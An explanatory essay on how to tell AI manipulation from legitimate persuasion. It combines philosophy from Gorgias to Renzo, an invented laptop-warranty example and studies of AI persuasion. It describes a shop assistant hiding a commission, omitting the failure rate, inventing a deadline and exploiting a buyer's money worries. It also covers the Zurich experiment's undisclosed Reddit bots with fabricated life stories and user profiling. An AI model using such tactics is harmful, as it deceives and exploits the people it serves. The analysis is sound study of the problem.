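# Distinguishing manipulation from legitimate persuasion by AI

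## What do persuasion, manipulation and coercion mean?

Persuasion, manipulation and coercion are three ways in which one party gets another to believe or do something. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over where one ends and the next begins, because the answer affects whether a patient's consent counts, whether a contract holds and whether an advertiser has cheated a customer. The question now also applies to chatbots, which advise people on purchases, illness, politics and relationships. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that in experiments AI-generated text can influence people as effectively as human-written text.

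In the broad sense, persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. The term is morally neutral and covers both a doctor explaining a scan and a swindler deceiving a victim. Rational persuasion is narrower and means influencing someone with reasons and evidence that they can examine and reject.

Coercion is getting someone to act by force or by a threat that leaves no reasonable alternative. In *Coercion*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener distinguishes physical coercion, which moves or confines a person's body, from volitional coercion, which arranges their situation so that they must act to avoid harm. The standard example of volitional coercion is a robber's "your money or your life". A chatbot that only converses cannot use force, so only volitional coercion, which usually works by threats, is relevant to it. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse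 off unless they comply, whereas an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do.

Whether a proposal would make someone worse off depends on the baseline. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still frames the debate, distinguished what would normally happen from what morality requires. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a service. This is an offer compared with what would normally happen, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick called it a threat because the slave would prefer the moral course of events to the normal one. Others think that some offers coerce too. Joel Feinberg imagined a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him.

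Manipulation is harder to define. It is usually defined as influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, finds this definition in one of the first philosophical papers on the subject, from the 1970s, and suggests that it appeals to people because guilt trips, flattery, leading questions, exaggeration and wearing someone down have so little in common that it is easier to say what they are not than what they are. This definition does not settle whether all influence of this kind is manipulation, and philosophers still dispute the exact definition. Most people use the word as a criticism. Deception, which is causing someone to hold a false belief, overlaps with manipulation, and there is also a dispute about whether deception requires intent.

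The accusation "you manipulated me" claims both that an influence was manipulative and that it was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls the corresponding questions the identification question, which is what makes an influence manipulative, and the evaluation question, which is when and why manipulation is wrong. The questions are separate, but an answer to one limits the answers open to the other. Suppose someone defines manipulation as every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and adds that manipulation is always wrong. Then any influence short of coercion is wrong unless it is rational persuasion, a conclusion few people would accept.

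Cohen counts several acts from a man's ordinary morning as manipulation. The man sets his alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry himself out of bed. He tells his small daughter that dressing faster than he does will show she is grown up. On the stairs, he gives a grouchy landlord a big smile to stay on his good side. If Cohen is right, a lot of manipulation is harmless. Anyone who wants the word to imply wrongdoing needs a narrower definition that excludes acts like smiling at the landlord.

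The same choice arises with coercion. What Kiener calls moralised views count only illegitimate proposals as coercion, so an employer's "sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercive and "do your job or I will fire you" is not. Non-moralised views count a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" as just as coercive as a robber's demand. These views let us identify coercion without judging whether it is justified, but their defenders often concede that the views cannot directly explain when coercion makes consent invalid.

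### What shapes a chatbot's influence

A chatbot generates its sentences as it responds, using a language model. Developers train this program on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The text includes textbooks and court judgments as well as sales scripts, sermons and love letters, so patterns of both honest explanation and hard selling end up in the model.

Developers then adjust the model through post-training, which according to Bengio and colleagues accounts for a growing part of recent improvements in capability. In one common method, people compare answers and pick the one they prefer, and further training makes similar answers more likely. These preferences are an imperfect measure of what is good for the user, since a person may well prefer a flattering answer to one that corrects them.

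The last party is the operator, the business that builds a product on the developer's model. The operator gives the model standing instructions that users generally do not see, such as to keep answers brief, talk only about laptops and mention the warranty. If the chatbot then pesters customers, the cause may be the sales scripts, the raters' preferences or the operator's instructions, and quite possibly nobody asked for pestering.

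### The warranty case

An invented example makes the distinctions easier to see. An online shop's AI assistant advises people buying laptops. A one-year warranty costs 120 euros, a repair costs 300 euros, and 5% of laptops fail within the year. The warranty therefore saves a buyer 0.05 × 300 = 15 euros on average, which is an eighth of its price. It would break even only if 40% of the laptops failed, since 0.40 × 300 = 120.

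Buying the warranty can still make sense. People insure against losses they could not absorb, and some buyers would struggle to find 300 euros at short notice. But the buyer is certain to lose the 120 euros and has only a one-in-twenty chance of facing the 300-euro bill. For the warranty to be worth its price, losing 300 euros must be at least twenty times as bad for that buyer as losing 120. This will be true of a few people, who can judge their own situation better than the assistant can.

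The assistant might go about its advice in seven ways:

1. It gives all the figures: the price, the repair cost and the 5%.
2. It gives the figures and adds a vivid but fair picture of a breakdown, with a dead screen the night before a deadline and a week without a machine.
3. It recommends the warranty and does not disclose that the shop earns a commission on each one.
4. It says only true things (a repair costs 300 euros, the warranty covers it) but omits the 5%.
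5. It raises the offer when the buyer has just confessed to worrying about money.
6. It invents a deadline, telling the buyer that the warranty is available only until midnight.
7. It keeps asking after the buyer has refused.

None of these is coercion, because the buyer can still order the laptop alone or close the window. It would be coercion if the shop took payment for the laptop and then refused to ship it until the buyer added the warranty. That would leave the buyer worse off than they would normally be, and worse off than if the shop did what it owes them, so it is a threat by either of Nozick's measures.

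Giving all the figures is a clear case of rational persuasion, but the assistant still has to choose how to word them. "One in twenty fails" and "nineteen in twenty never need a repair" state the same fact, but one may sell more warranties than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a medical parallel, in which some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% death rate. The midnight deadline is a lie, and hardly anyone would defend it. Reasonable people disagree about the remaining cases, partly because they are looking at different things. One person looks at how the assistant influences the buyer, another at what the assistant and the buyer know, and a third at what the advice is for.

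### The ancient dispute over rhetoric

The first recorded English use of "manipulation" in the psychological sense that Cohen reports dates from 1828, but the worry about it is much older. In Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BC, large juries and assemblies decided lawsuits and questions of war after listening to speeches, and professional teachers called sophists trained people to give them. Four texts from that world already contain much of the later argument.

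The earliest is Gorgias's *Encomium of Helen* (1972 translation), a showpiece by the most famous of these teachers. Gorgias sets out to clear Helen of blame for going to Troy. He argues that she went because of fate and the gods, because someone carried her off by force, because speech persuaded her, or because she fell in love, and that she was not at fault in any of these cases. To show that speech can act on the soul directly, he points to poetry, which makes people shudder and weep over the fortunes of strangers. He says speech has this power because people remember the past poorly, see little of the present and cannot foresee the future, so they have to rely on opinion, which is slippery. He compares speech to drugs, some of which end a disease and others a life. Some speeches likewise delight or embolden, while others "drug and bewitch the soul with a kind of evil persuasion".

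In the *Encomium on Helen*, Gorgias concludes that the persuader does wrong, as a kidnapper does, and that the persuaded person is merely unlucky. How closely he meant to equate persuasion with force is uncertain. In the 1972 translation, persuasion has the form of necessity but lacks its power. Kathleen Freeman's 1948 summary treats persuasion as equivalent to force, but she marks the passage as corrupt. Gorgias also ends by calling the speech a diversion for himself.

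Even taken as a game, Gorgias's argument is awkward for anyone who hopes to separate good influence from bad by its method. He lists the theories of astronomers and the debates of philosophers alongside courtroom oratory as examples of speech that bends the mind, so he doesn't exempt reasoned argument. He does explain why ignorance matters so much. A 5% failure rate is about as close to foreknowledge as a laptop buyer can come, and the assistant that leaves it out keeps the buyer in the ignorance that, on his account, makes speech strongest.

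In Plato's *Gorgias* (1925 translation), Socrates cross-examines Gorgias about rhetoric. They agree that rhetoric produces persuasion, but that teaching does too, since anyone who teaches arithmetic persuades the pupil. Because beliefs can be false but knowledge cannot, Socrates concludes that there are two kinds of persuasion, one that produces knowledge and one that produces belief without it. An orator in court can produce only the second, because he has a short time and a large crowd.

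In Plato's dialogue, Gorgias boasts that he has often persuaded patients to accept medicine or surgery when his brother, a doctor, could not. He adds that an orator competing with a doctor for a public post as physician would win it. Socrates replies that this would work only on people who know no medicine, so an ignorant speaker convinces ignorant listeners better than an expert can. Gorgias defends rhetoric against the charge of misuse by comparing it to boxing. If a trained boxer hits his father, the boxer is to blame, not his trainer or the art. But Gorgias weakens this defence by agreeing that he would also teach his pupils justice. Socrates gets him to accept that whoever has learned justice is just, and that a just orator would never misuse the skill.

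Socrates' own verdict is harsher. He calls rhetoric a knack for giving pleasure, a branch of flattery that stands to justice as cookery stands to medicine. He charges that it "aims at the pleasant and ignores the best" and that it can give no account of the things it applies. If a cook and a doctor had to argue about food before a jury of boys, he says, the doctor would starve. The comparison fits training on human approval uncomfortably well, at least where the raters cannot tell a correct answer from a pleasing one. But the story of the patients is a difficulty for Plato. In it Gorgias, who has no medical knowledge, persuades sick people to accept the treatment that the doctor knows they need. He gives them belief without knowledge but does not aim at their pleasure, so whether he did wrong depends on which of these is the fault.

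In the *Phaedrus* (1914 translation), another of Plato's dialogues, Socrates argues that rhetoric can be respectable if the speaker knows both the truth of the matter and the audience. To illustrate the first condition, he imagines an orator who does not know what a horse is and recommends a donkey to an equally ignorant audience as a fine mount for war. For the second, he says the speaker must study the soul to give it "the desired belief and virtue", as a doctor studies the body to give it health. This means classifying souls and speeches, and learning which kind of person yields to which kind of speech and why.

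Today this would be called personalisation, which means adapting a message to what one knows or infers about its recipient. Plato's Socrates treats it as the mark of a real art. An assistant that notices a buyer's money worries and times its offer accordingly has some of the skill he asks for. It may also have all the facts, in which case a lack of knowledge can't be the reason if the timing is objectionable. Socrates sees part of the problem when he remarks that anyone who wants to deceive others without being fooled needs an accurate grasp of the truth. Knowledge makes people better at deceiving as well as advising, so the moral difference between the two depends largely on that phrase about virtue.

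Aristotle's *Rhetoric* defines rhetoric as the ability to see the available means of persuasion in any given case. A speaker can supply three: the speaker's own character, so far as the speech makes it seem trustworthy; the emotions of the audience, since people judge differently when friendly and when hostile; and the argument, which proves its point or appears to. Juries and assemblies have to decide without certainty, and some audiences cannot follow a technical proof. An honest speaker who refuses to learn persuasion will lose to a dishonest one and be partly to blame. This view is far from the charge that rhetoric is flattery. It also applies to the laptop buyer, who has to decide without knowing whether this particular machine will fail.

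Aristotle answers the complaint that people can misuse rhetoric by saying that the same is true of strength, health, wealth and every other good except virtue. He says that what makes someone a sophist is "not his faculty, but his moral purpose". But he also objects to some methods. He compares moving a judge to anger, envy or pity to warping a carpenter's rule before using it, and he approves of courts that forbid talk about anything outside the case.

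Scholars have long puzzled over how this fits with the rest of the book, which analyses the emotions at length. One answer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002), is that he objects to appeals that distract jurors from the question, so that they side with a party without judging the case. Scholars disagree about how much this rules out. Some think argument is central and that character and emotion support it; others think each means of persuasion must itself give the listener a good ground for the conclusion. The fair picture of a breakdown is probably acceptable on either reading, because breakdowns are what the warranty covers. The undisclosed commission looks worse on the second reading, because it makes the buyer's trust in the adviser a poor ground for buying.

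The *Gorgias* and Aristotle would judge the assistant that omits the 5% differently, and the difference depends on whether the shop withheld the figure, which the buyer cannot see. If the shop never supplied the figure, the assistant had nothing to withhold. Its advice is still defective by the standard of the *Gorgias*, because it produces belief without knowledge and the adviser knows no more than the buyer. By Aristotle's standard for a sophist, nothing is wrong, since nobody meant to mislead. If the shop had the figure and told the assistant to leave it out, the buyer would read the same words, but Aristotle would condemn the purpose behind them, which is the shop's rather than the assistant's.

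## Does manipulation bypass reason?

Aristotle located the sophist's fault in his purpose, but many modern philosophers focus on what happens in the mind of the person being influenced. On their view, a manipulator either bypasses a person's reason or subverts it by making it work badly. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, calls this the dominant view and argues that it is false. By reason he means the ordinary capacities to check one's beliefs by logic, weigh options against one's values, change one's mind on new information and act on the result.

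The view that manipulation bypasses reason is attractive because people contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, so it seems natural that manipulation works by something other than reason. Gorin suspects that people also have a moral motive for holding this view, because they think of manipulation as bad and rational persuasion as good, and assume that no single act can be both.

### From hypnosis to dressing for an interview

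The strictest version counts influence as manipulation only if deliberation plays no part in how it works. The usual examples are hypnosis, conditioning and subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the popular image almost certainly wildly exaggerates their power. Gorin adds a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean has psychologists brainwash a lecturer into new values so that she will work harder.

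Very little of what people call manipulation bypasses reason altogether. When a mother asks her son whether he can't spare one Sunday after all she has done for him, he deliberates about what she did and what he owes her, even if guilt weighs too heavily in his decision. Gorin's counterexample is a politician, sceptical of religion, who quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The trick depends on their reasoning, because they must infer that he is like them and treat that as a reason to vote for him.

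A text chatbot can hardly influence anyone who does not read and interpret its sentences, so on the strict version almost nothing it writes would be manipulation. Even the invented midnight deadline in the warranty case would not count, because the buyer reasons sensibly from the false premise that the offer ends tonight to the conclusion that there is no time to think it over.

Eric Cave's version is less demanding. According to the encyclopedia, he separates "concerns", which are conscious attitudes in favour of something, from unconscious motives, and defines "motive manipulation" as influence that works through unconscious motives. Gorin borrows an example from him in which a man has grudgingly agreed to see a play with a friend. Halfway to the theatre, he triggers her buried compulsion to check the stove. The compulsion overrides her decision to go to the play, so she turns back and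 they miss it, as he intended.

Cave rightly does not claim that all manipulation is of this kind. The son knows that he loves his mother, and the laptop buyer who has just admitted worrying about money is aware of the worry that the assistant then uses.

The broadest version counts any influence by non-rational means as manipulation, even if the person deliberates throughout. The encyclopedia introduces it with Joseph Raz's claim that manipulation, unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options but instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Guilt trips and flattery now count, but so does much that seems innocent. An applicant who wears a suit to an interview hopes to make an impression, although his clothes that day are poor evidence of what he is usually like. Someone who asks "how would you feel if she did that to you?" is appealing to the Golden Rule, but may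 be relying more on feeling than on fact.

If we call the suit harmless manipulation, like Cohen's smile at the landlord, we still need to know what separates harmless manipulation from wrongful manipulation. Using Raz's verb, we could say that the suit isn't manipulation because it hardly perverts anyone's decision, but only if we can already tell perverting a decision from merely influencing it.

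### The dilemma of emotional appeals

Graphic warnings about smoking illustrate the difficulty. The encyclopedia takes the example from Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and notes that such warnings are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell people nothing new. A photograph of a diseased lung may get a smoker to quit even if he has known the statistics for twenty years and the photograph gives him no new information.

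If emotion lies outside reason, the photograph moved him by non-rational means and was therefore manipulation. The same would be true of the vivid picture of a laptop breakdown, even though the assistant also gave the buyer all the figures.

A defender of the view can reply that emotion and reason are not so separate. Fear fits a real danger much as a true belief fits the facts, and a smoker who can recite the death rate but feels nothing has arguably failed to take it in. On this broader idea of reason, the photograph helps him think. But people can also fear too much, or fear the wrong thing, so not every emotional appeal is rational. The theory therefore needs a test of which emotions fit, and the encyclopedia points out that this is close to the question bypassing was supposed to answer.

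The breakdown picture shows how hard such a test would be to write. A dead screen the night before a deadline is a fair example of a breakdown, but a rare one. If the buyer has ten deadlines a year and a failure is equally likely on any day, the chance that the laptop dies the night before one is 0.05 × 10/365, or about 1 in 730. A buyer who pictures that night and forgets the 5% will be too afraid of a breakdown.

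The fear may also have little to do with the purchase. A warranty pays the 300-euro bill, but it does not fix the screen before morning, and unless the shop lends out a replacement, the buyer spends the week without a machine either way. By contrast, a smoker who quits does lower the risk shown in the photograph. An emotion can therefore fit the event but be out of proportion to its likelihood or irrelevant to the choice. The figures let the buyer correct the first error, but to notice the second, the buyer has to think about what the 120 euros buys.

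Advertising often appeals to emotions that are only partly relevant to the choice. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein recalls a scene from the television series *Mad Men* in which an advertising man pitches Kodak's new slide projector with pictures of a happy family. The family is his own, and it has since broken up. Nostalgia has some relevance here, because many people would use a projector to look at old family pictures, but it is a weak reason to prefer this projector to another.

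### Influence that makes reasoning worse

On several recent accounts, manipulation need not bypass reason but is still hostile to it. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) describes it as influence that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. This leaves open what respect requires, and Jason Hanna, Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo give more specific accounts.

Hanna's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from a 2015 article, covers at least some types of manipulation. It requires the intentional use of non-rational means that worsen the target's deliberation. This excludes the smoking photograph and the Golden Rule, which normally make people think better, but includes the guilt trip when the guilt exceeds the offence. The suit is harder to classify because it may make the interviewer's judgement slightly worse.

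Hanna still holds that manipulation requires non-rational means, but Gorin's most surprising cases involve none. In one, a man plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To earn your trust, he spends that time giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Every argument you heard was good and you were right to accept it, but if you later read his journal, you could reasonably say he had been manipulating you all along.

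In another case, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming. She adopts whatever other policies poll well, argues for them persuasively and wins, mostly with votes from people who oppose her environmental plans. Gorin thinks she acted manipulatively even if the popular policies were also the right ones. He argues that a manipulator cares whether a reason works, not whether it is good, and will use good reasons when they work best.

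This leads to his later definition of manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", which the encyclopedia quotes from 2018. One natural way to understand tracking is that an honest adviser would have given different advice if the reasons had pointed the other way, while a manipulator would have given the same advice.

Some readers will think that the man with the journal was only preparing to manipulate. They disagree with Gorin about whether to judge an influence by the reasons the person received or by how the influencer chose those reasons. If only the reasons received matter, sound arguments can never be manipulation.

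According to the encyclopedia, Renzo (2025) holds that a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, and does so by using their rational faculties. Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, had already explained how this works in cases of deception. The manipulator gives the victim apparent reasons that do not match her actual ones. The victim then deliberates in earnest, and the harder she tries to do what she has reason to do, the more she fails.

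This explains why hitting someone on the head is not manipulation. Like manipulation, the blow stops them acting on their reasons, but it leaves no deliberation to exploit. Tom Sawyer does exploit his friends' deliberation. He pretends to enjoy painting a fence, so they decide for themselves to spend the afternoon painting it. On Renzo's account, the interference must also be intentional. If a maid had accidentally left Desdemona's handkerchief in Cassio's room, Othello would have been misled but not manipulated.

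On Renzo's account, people can fall short in two ways. They may do what they have reason not to do. His example is buying a needlessly expensive insurance policy, which is what the 120-euro warranty is for most laptop buyers. They may also do the right thing for the wrong reason. If a buyer with no savings buys the warranty only because of the invented midnight deadline, the assistant's message has manipulated her even though the warranty makes sense for her, assuming that somebody intended the effect.

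Gorin's man with the journal is a difficult case for Renzo, because you trusted good advice and acted well on it, so you never fell short. Renzo could answer that the man was aiming at a failure he never caused, but then the manipulation would seem to lie in his plan rather than in his advice.

### Which reasons?

The encyclopedia objects to all these repairs because "reasons" can mean many things. Someone's subjective reasons depend on what they already believe and want, while objective reasons depend on how things are. Prudential reasons concern a person's own interest, and moral reasons may concern other people's. A definition is hard to assess until it specifies which of these kinds of reasons a manipulator interferes with.

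The choice between subjective and objective standards changes the result even in a shop. Suppose the buyer wrongly believes that half of all laptops fail in the first year. On that belief, the warranty saves 0.5 × 300 = 150 euros on average, more than its price of 120. At the true rate of 5%, it saves 15, so the buyer loses 105 euros on average. An assistant that omits the true rate and leaves the mistake uncorrected has not disturbed the buyer's reasoning by subjective standards, but by objective standards it has helped the buyer towards a bad purchase.

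In Gorin's case of Ms Jackson, a patient's own aims conflict with moral reasons. She is ninety, has at most six months to live and insists on a costly, scarce treatment for an ailment that does not threaten her life. Her doctor thinks that a younger or healthier patient should have it and has already decided not to provide it. He truthfully tells her that the treatment has a 10% death rate, rather than a 90% survival rate, and she declines. Given what she wants, this is a mistake, but if the doctor is right about the other patient, moral reasons favoured the outcome. Gorin's judgement that the doctor manipulated her is easiest to explain if her choice is judged by her own aims.

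Another of his cases shows the limits of that standard. Jacques believes that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit, presents him with the strongest arguments against God's existence. Jacques reflects, accepts them and kills himself. He reasoned correctly from what he believed and valued, yet James clearly seems to have manipulated him. To argue that James subverted Jacques's reason, critics have to appeal to reasons for living that Jacques did not recognise.

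Renzo suggests something in between. In the deceptive cases he analyses, the manipulator takes the victim's goals and values as they are and confuses her about what they require. We could therefore measure people's choices against their own goals and the real facts. This works well for the laptop buyer, because it takes account of the buyer's dislike of risk but not the buyer's mistaken belief about the failure rate. It also fits Ms Jackson, who wanted to live longer and did not grasp how good her chances were. It does not settle the case of Jacques, because any mistake he made was about what makes a life worth living.

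### Warmth, sympathy and alarm from a chatbot

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they have chest pain spreading down one arm and will probably wait until morning. The chatbot replies with alarm and urges them to call an ambulance. On the broadest version of the bypassing view, any part of the alarm that goes beyond the medical facts is manipulation. That is a good reason to reject this version. Under Hanna's definition, the alarm is not manipulation, because it helps the person give the danger its proper weight. The same tone about an uninsured laptop would probably make a buyer deliberate less well.

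Sympathy is harder to judge. If the buyer mentions money troubles, "that sounds stressful" is a fitting reply. But if the assistant then recommends the warranty without disclosing the shop's commission, the buyer may take the sympathy as a sign that the assistant is on their side. That seems like a reason to follow the advice but isn't one. Renzo would call this manipulation if someone intended it. It is disputed whether a chatbot can intend anything, but a shop that instructs its assistant to sympathise before selling clearly can.

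It is uncertain how much such friendliness changes what people do. A forum review, *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots*, cites a 2003 meta-analysis of influence at work, in which ingratiation was modestly linked to compliance and to being liked, with effects that seemed small and brief. According to the review, flattery also backfires once it becomes obvious. These findings are about colleagues and bosses, so a chatbot's flattery may work differently.

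Gorin's definition causes the most trouble for a model that is friendly to everyone. If raters preferred friendly answers in training, the model may be equally warm whether the warranty is a good buy or a bad one, and any sale the warmth produces has nothing to do with the warranty's merits. But the same is true of a polite shop clerk, and few people would call politeness manipulation. It seems fairer to apply the test to the advice. A warm assistant might recommend the warranty only to buyers who could not afford a 300-euro bill, or it might recommend it to everybody. A buyer without savings would get the same friendly recommendation in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing what the assistant says to different buyers.

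## Must manipulation be hidden?

A buyer who sees only her own conversation with a shop's AI assistant cannot tell whether it recommends the warranty to everybody. Some philosophers think this kind of ignorance is what makes influence manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the best-known version of this view in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, which discusses targeted advertising and online platforms. They define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of.

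Their reason concerns autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices. Someone who knows that another person wants to sway her can discount the advice, ask somebody neutral or walk away. If she doesn't know, she makes a choice that feels like her own but that someone else has arranged. A robbery victim, by contrast, can explain why he handed over the money. On this account, manipulation doesn't require lies or bad advice. If your friends know you want to drink less and post true articles about alcohol and weight gain where you are bound to see them, they have manipulated you, even if you are glad of the result.

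The three authors are particularly worried about digital technology. Constant tracking makes people's weaknesses easy to discover, and a website, unlike a billboard, can change what each visitor sees and when. People also look through their devices rather than at them, as with a pair of glasses, so they rarely ask why a screen shows what it shows. Tracking and tailoring matter at least as much with chatbots, because users volunteer details about their money and their marriages. The comparison with glasses fits chatbots less well, because a chatbot addresses its user, who usually knows that a machine is answering. But the user cannot see the operator's instructions or the training behind the answer.

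Cass Sunstein has objected that "hidden" is hard to define. He asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. One reply is that smokers can roughly guess why the pictures are there, and that people rely on such reasonable assumptions all the time. On this view, an influence is hidden when it violates those assumptions. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking instead, smokers could rightly feel manipulated even though they had understood the pictures.

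### Hidden influence or hidden intention?

In the bribery example, the pictures are in plain view and only the purpose is secret, so it matters what has to be hidden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Alan Ware gave an early answer in 1981, when he wrote that the target of manipulation does not know or understand how someone is influencing her. Under Alan Strudler's stricter condition, from 2005, the influence works only because the person is unaware of the chain of events behind it. He claimed only that this condition is sufficient for manipulation, not that every case meets it.

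The two conditions can give different results for the undisclosed commission. Ware's is met if the buyer doesn't know that the shop earns money on each warranty. Strudler's is met only if she would not have bought the warranty had she known. A buyer with no savings might well have bought it anyway, in which case only Ware's condition is met. Strudler's condition has the practical advantage that researchers can test it by disclosing the hidden fact and checking whether the influence still works.

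Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield think that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, while Whitfield holds that they use methods that obscure their intentions and make them deniable. This view easily accounts for Gorin's man with the journal, who argued soundly and openly but kept his plan secret.

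Nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are a problem for all of these views, because people commonly call them manipulation even though they are very hard to miss. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times hides neither the influence nor the aim, and neither do friends who urge someone to smoke. Whitfield replies that manipulators need only plausible deniability, which is true of some guilt trips. A mother who asks her son for one Sunday "after all I've done for you" can say she was only asking, and he will find it hard to accuse her of anything. But the teenager cannot plausibly deny wanting the phone, and the nagging may still work.

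Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum go further and deny that open pressure is manipulation. They say that if the son can't resist the guilt trip, his mother has coerced him, and if he can resist but gives in, she has persuaded him with bad reasons. Neither claim is convincing. Even if he can't resist, the son still has reasonable alternatives, so this isn't coercion in the usual sense. And calling it persuasion with bad reasons leaves out that his mother may have chosen the reason because he finds it hard to refuse.

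The same problem arises when the shop's assistant keeps asking after the buyer has refused. If manipulation must be hidden, the assistant is not manipulating her. We could accept that and object to the pestering as something other than manipulation, but a rule against hidden influence would then not prohibit it. It seems better to treat concealment as common in manipulation but not required for it.

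### Four things an AI can hide

An AI can hide at least four things from the person it talks to: that it is an AI, whom it serves, what it is trying to achieve, and how someone has tailored its words. Disclosing one of them need not reveal the others.

In the warranty case, the buyer already knows that the assistant is an AI, so telling her this does not reveal what else it may be hiding. If the assistant does not mention the commission, she does not know how far its advice serves the shop. If it presents itself as a neutral adviser although the operator has told it to sell, she is wrong about its aim. If it makes the offer just after she has mentioned money worries, she may think the timing is a coincidence.

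Yet this is the fact most labels disclose, and the EU's AI Act includes a duty to disclose it. How much such labels protect people is partly an empirical question.

### Do labels weaken the effect?

In *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings*, Hedrih (2026) reports an online experiment in Germany in which participants rated a short text about nutrition. A note that AI had written the text made no meaningful difference to the ratings. However, only about 42% of the people who read the labelled version reported that it mentioned a source. Perhaps readers did not care who wrote the advice, or perhaps most of them did not notice the note. If the label lowered ratings by ten points among the 42% who noticed it and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by only 4.2 points, which a small experiment could easily miss. Ratings of a text are also not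 a direct measure of whether readers believe it.

Some experiments avoid this problem because participants know they are talking to an AI. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) mentions one in which conspiracy theorists volunteered to chat with an AI. After three exchanges, about a quarter of them had lost faith in their theory. So people can change their minds even when they know they are talking to a machine. To find out whether that knowledge weakened the effect, researchers would need a comparison group that believed the AI was human.

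*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion with a hidden aim. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that stealthily argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's views vary), equivalent to one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

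The results show that an AI can be very persuasive without hiding its aim, and that an AI with a hidden aim persuades little when users choose the topic. They don't show that openness itself makes an AI more persuasive. The AI in the open conversation set out to persuade, while the stealthy chatbot had to wait for an opening, and people may rarely bring up economic policy while asking for help with an email. A shift of one percentage point could still matter in a close election if a popular chatbot moved everyone by that much.

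By Strudler's condition, most of the persuasion in these experiments was not manipulation, because it did not depend on ignorance. This small body of evidence suggests that a label is a weak defence against persuasion. A better argument for labels is that people may want to choose whom they discuss their opinions with, whatever the effect on those opinions. In 2025, members of a large debating forum learned that researchers had taken this choice away from them.

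### The Zurich experiment

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta". The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI-generated comments. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich broke that rule to test how well language models persuade people who don't know they are in an experiment.

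Their draft results, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describe an almost entirely automated system. A program assigned each suitable new post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read up to a hundred of the author's earlier posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the "community aligned" condition, the researchers used a model they had further trained on comments that had won deltas. The system generated sixteen candidate replies, another model ranked them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after at least ten minutes. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

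Many of the comments included an invented life story. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes an account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments. According to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the team started with 34 accounts, but 21 were shadow-banned within two weeks, which hid their posts from everyone else. The team nevertheless reports in its draft that no user ever suspected AI of writing the comments.

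Ordinary top-level comments by humans earned a delta 2.7% of the time, compared with 18% for the personalised comments, 16.8% for the generic ones and 9% for the community-aligned ones. The draft places the personalised comments in the 99th percentile of the forum's regular commenters.

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded more than half because the posts later disappeared, which left 478. If the three groups were about the same size, the remaining comments won roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the excluded posts would have produced a delta, 70 out of 1,061 is 6.6%, more than twice the human rate. The advantage of personalised over generic comments is much less certain, because it is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The profiling may have added nothing. A delta is also a public gesture on a forum where people go to have their minds changed, so it does not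 show that anyone still held the new view a week later.

Users of r/changemyview expect commenters to try to change their minds, so that part of the aim was open, and they could examine the arguments. But they did not know that the commenter was an AI working for a research team, that the team was collecting data on them, or that a program might have profiled them. The life stories also made the arguments less open than they looked. When someone argues from years of work in a shelter, the experience is part of the evidence, and readers could not check it.

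### What the moderators, Reddit and the university did

The researchers made a planned disclosure to the forum's moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. In their announcement, *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) wrote that they would have refused permission if asked. They had requested an apology, asked the researchers not to publish and complained to the university. They also reported that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments in their approved plan to personalised ones without first going back to the ethics committee.

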